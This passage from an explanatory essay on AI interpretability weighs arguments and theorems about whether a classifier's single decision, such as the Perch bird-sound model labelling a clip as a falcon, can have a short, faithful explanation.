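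Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make a similar argument about the largest AI models in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. The weights of such a model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. They suggest that if such a short explanation were possible, the model could probably have been far smaller.

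Both arguments are plausible for an account of everything a network has learned, but a single decision uses only part of what it learned. Most of what Perch learned about frogs has little effect on how it classifies a falcon call. Similarly, nobody can write down rules for perfect play in Go, but players can often explain why a particular move was good, for example because it saved a group of stones in the corner.

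Hendrycks and Hiscott argue against building explanations up from single units and circuits, but they favour higher-level descriptions. They compare AI models with the weather, which meteorologists don't try to predict by following every molecule. A meteorologist can still explain yesterday's rain by a cold front, which is much larger than a molecule but only part of the weather. Hendrycks and Hiscott would presumably agree, because they want researchers to start with patterns of activity across many units, an approach called representation engineering.

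Their warning about unusual cases is more relevant to the falcon. A short description of a network tends to leave out the cases that don't fit its general pattern, and these are often where mistakes are dangerous. "Perch labels harsh, fast calls as falcons" might be true of most clips but not the one from the quarry. A general description therefore can't explain this label until somebody has checked that it holds for this clip.

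Lillicrap and Kording propose explaining the training instead. The code that defines and trains an image classifier is fewer than 100 lines long, and people understand it. This can help with questions about the whole network, such as why Perch might have learned to use background sounds. But the same code and training produced every label Perch gives, so they can't explain why it labelled this clip a falcon and the next a jay.

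They also allow that someone may yet find an "intermediate language" for trained networks. It would have to let people write a powerful network directly, without training it. That is a very high standard, though Olah and colleagues met it on a tiny scale when they set the weights of a curve detector by hand. An explanation of one label could fall far short of that standard and still be useful.

### Computations without a shortcut

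Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, has a different reason for pessimism. Some processes are computationally irreducible, which means that nobody can find out how they end more quickly than by going through all the steps. Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, connects this with training:

1. Training keeps whatever works, whether or not a person could understand it.
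2. Most of what works is complicated and computationally irreducible.
3. So trained networks generally have no high-level explanation, and one can only observe that they happen to work.

Wolfram supports this with experiments on grids of black and white cells, in which simple rules determine each row from the one above. In one experiment, every position in the grid used one of two rules, and the goal was a pattern that starts from one black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. A program repeatedly switched the rule at a random position and kept the change unless it made the result worse. It found many solutions, and most looked as if they worked by accident. He could construct an easily understood solution by using the second rule at one well-chosen position, but the random search didn't normally find it.

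This is good evidence that a search can miss a simple solution. It is weaker evidence for the second premise, since Wolfram mostly infers irreducibility from how complicated the patterns look. The networks that multiply modulo a prime number also looked messy until someone described them using logarithms. Wolfram's random search also had no equivalent of the penalty on large weights that pushed the clock-face network towards a tidy method.

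Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow for every part of a network. The Game of Life can simulate any computer, so there is no general shortcut for predicting what its patterns will do, but some of them, such as Dennett's gliders, are easy to predict.

Wolfram accepts this point and calls it an important loophole. He thinks every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", such as the simple laws that describe a gas of many molecules. He is less sure that the pockets in a trained network will relate to what people care about. At least one does, because the car detector that looks for windows above wheels has a short description and recognises something people want recognised. Researchers would have to look to find out whether Perch has such a pocket for fast repetition.

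### Rules that nobody has written

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes the boldest claim of all. It relies on the history of expert systems, programs from the 1980s whose makers interviewed specialists and turned their answers into if-then rules. In outline:

1. Suppose people could fully explain a language model, in the sense of writing readable rules that describe its behaviour on every input.
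2. Those rules would amount to an expert system.
3. Expert systems are weaker than language models.
4. So no such rules can exist, and a model's valuable abilities are exactly the ones that rules can't capture.

Someone could make the same argument about identifying birds by sound, since the software that scanned spectrograms for fixed properties did worse than the networks that replaced it.

The argument fails at the third step, which is true only of the expert systems people have built so far. Readable rules that matched a language model on every input would be an expert system as capable as the model. The failures of the 1980s show only that specialists couldn't put everything they knew into rules. Someone might still be able to extract rules from a network, where every number can be inspected.

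The last step of Cheng's argument would go too far even if complete rules were impossible. A partial account could cover the most valuable abilities and leave out unimportant ones. Cheng gives no reason why the abilities it leaves out should be exactly the valuable ones.

Cheng also gives a deeper reason why rules fail. Human thought works with separate words and symbols, while the quantities in a network vary continuously and all depend on each other. Cheng compares this with the skill of Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade is, which depends on how hard he has pushed. On this view, Cook Ding can't write his skill down because no list of separate rules has the right structure.

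However, Cheng counts mathematical formulas among the tools that have this limitation, even though formulas routinely describe continuous quantities that depend on each other. The toy network's formula has only three coefficients, but it is exact for infinitely many calls. Cook Ding's skill may well be too complicated for any manual, but its continuity alone doesn't settle whether one could be written. Cheng does support research into local and approximate explanations, and explaining the falcon label requires nothing more.

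### What the theorems prove

Two recent papers replace these arguments with mathematics. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function that takes the same inputs as the model and tries to give the same outputs. Rao measures the complexity of a function by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes it. For any model f and any explanation g, the main theorem is:

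if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

Here c is a constant that depends only on the type of computer used to measure program length. To prove this, suppose g gave the same output as f for every input. Then the shortest program for g would also compute f, so f could not be more complex than g, which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem is correct, but it nearly restates the definition. It also guarantees only that an explanation will be wrong about at least one input. If each of the 160,000 readings in a Perch clip has 16 bits, the number of possible clips has about 770,000 digits. An explanation that was wrong about just one of these clips, perhaps a burst of static that nobody will ever record, would be consistent with the theorem and nearly perfect in practice.

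A short explanation might be wrong much more often. Rao considers yes-or-no functions chosen completely at random, for which the only full description is in effect a table of all the answers. Rao states that any explanation even slightly shorter than the table must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. That is too strong, because an explanation could store 60% of the table, guess the rest, and be wrong on only about 20% of the inputs. But the proof does work for explanations up to about 18% as long as the table, so random functions have no short and accurate account. Perch is not like these random functions, since it can recognise birds in new recordings.

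Rao also compares explanations of a whole model with explanations of its behaviour near one input. When both are judged by their largest error, the best local explanation of a given length is at least as accurate as the best global one. This is encouraging for anyone who needs to explain only one label, but accuracy near a single clip is too easy to achieve. For calls almost identical to the toy's falcon call, "the falcon share is about 90%" is short and nearly always right, but it gives no reason for the classifier's decision.

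A useful explanation has to stay accurate under the changes people want to ask about, such as a slower call or a recording without wind. The toy network's formula stays accurate for every call that keeps both hidden units active. Rao's theorem doesn't determine whether an equally short explanation would do the same for Perch.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, take the AI's performance into account as well. They prove that four things can't all be true: the task is complex, the AI is good at it, the explanation is short enough to understand, and the explanation is completely faithful. For a single input x and the right output y, their inequality is

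−log Q(y | x) + ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

Q(y | x) is the probability that the AI gives to the right output, so the first term is small if the AI is good. The explanation is ℓ bits long. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces the right output from the input, and c is the same constant for every AI and every input. If C is large and the AI is good, then ℓ has to be large too.

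The inequality restricts systems that write essays or draw pictures, because the shortest program that produces the right output could be very long. It hardly restricts a classifier, because a program can produce the right label by stating its number in the list of classes. For Perch's 14,795 classes, that number takes about 14 bits. So, apart from the constant, the minimum length the inequality sets for an explanation is at most about 14 bits, or two typed characters. The inequality therefore doesn't rule out a short, faithful explanation, though this doesn't show that one exists.

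The restriction can become severe again if the explanation must also reproduce what happens inside the network. Suzuki and Wang point out that treating the internal values as part of the output may make C much larger. However, they recommend explaining only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for a particular use, and they leave limits on approximate explanations to future work.

### Hard to find, sometimes easy to check

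An explanation could also exist but be practically impossible to find. In 2025, Federico Adolfi and colleagues studied how much computing it takes to find circuits in simple layered networks. They found that many natural tasks are intractable, such as finding the smallest part of a network that gives the same answer as the whole. If a conjecture that most computer scientists accept is true, no method can solve every case of such a task in a time that stays manageable as networks grow. In many cases, accepting an approximate answer doesn't help. They also found more modest tasks that computers can do quickly, such as finding a part that gives the right answer and includes at least one unit it needs to do so.

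These results help explain why interpretability researchers use so much guesswork and manual labour, but they don't show that the circuits are missing. Factoring a very large number can also be extremely hard, but every whole number above 1 has prime factors, and anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying. Similarly, a researcher who suspects that a group of units detects fast repetition can test the idea on one clip with a few runs of Perch, however long it took to think of it.

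The results also concern the hardest cases, and a particular question may be easy. For example, someone might want the smallest set of Perch's last 1,536 activations that accounts for 90% of the falcon's lead over the jay. There are about 10^462 possible subsets, too many to test, but each activation contributes separately to the lead, so one can rank the contributions and add them from the largest down until they reach 90%. Earlier layers, where most of the explanation would have to come from, offer no such easy method.

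In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues found a way to measure how useful an understanding of a network is. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers, and wrote computer-assisted proofs that each network is right at least a certain share of the time. The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input, which requires no understanding of how it works. With four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes about 16.8 million runs. A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once, which requires knowing something about how the network works.

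The researchers tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the network, and a more faithful understanding led to guarantees closer to the network's actual accuracy. This makes the argument about compression measurable. One can ask how strong a guarantee a description of a given length supports, rather than whether a network has a short and perfect description. For these small networks, the guarantees were often strong enough to be useful.

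The main obstacle was noise, the small errors with no apparent pattern that remained after the researchers had described a network's method. A proof had to allow for the possibility that these errors all pushed in the same direction. Perch is far larger and probably has far more of this noise. Someone might correctly explain that the falcon label depended on speed and still be unable to prove that every slower version of the call would get a lower score. It would be easier to run Perch on a hundred slowed-down versions. That would prove nothing about the speeds in between, but it would soon expose a wrong explanation.
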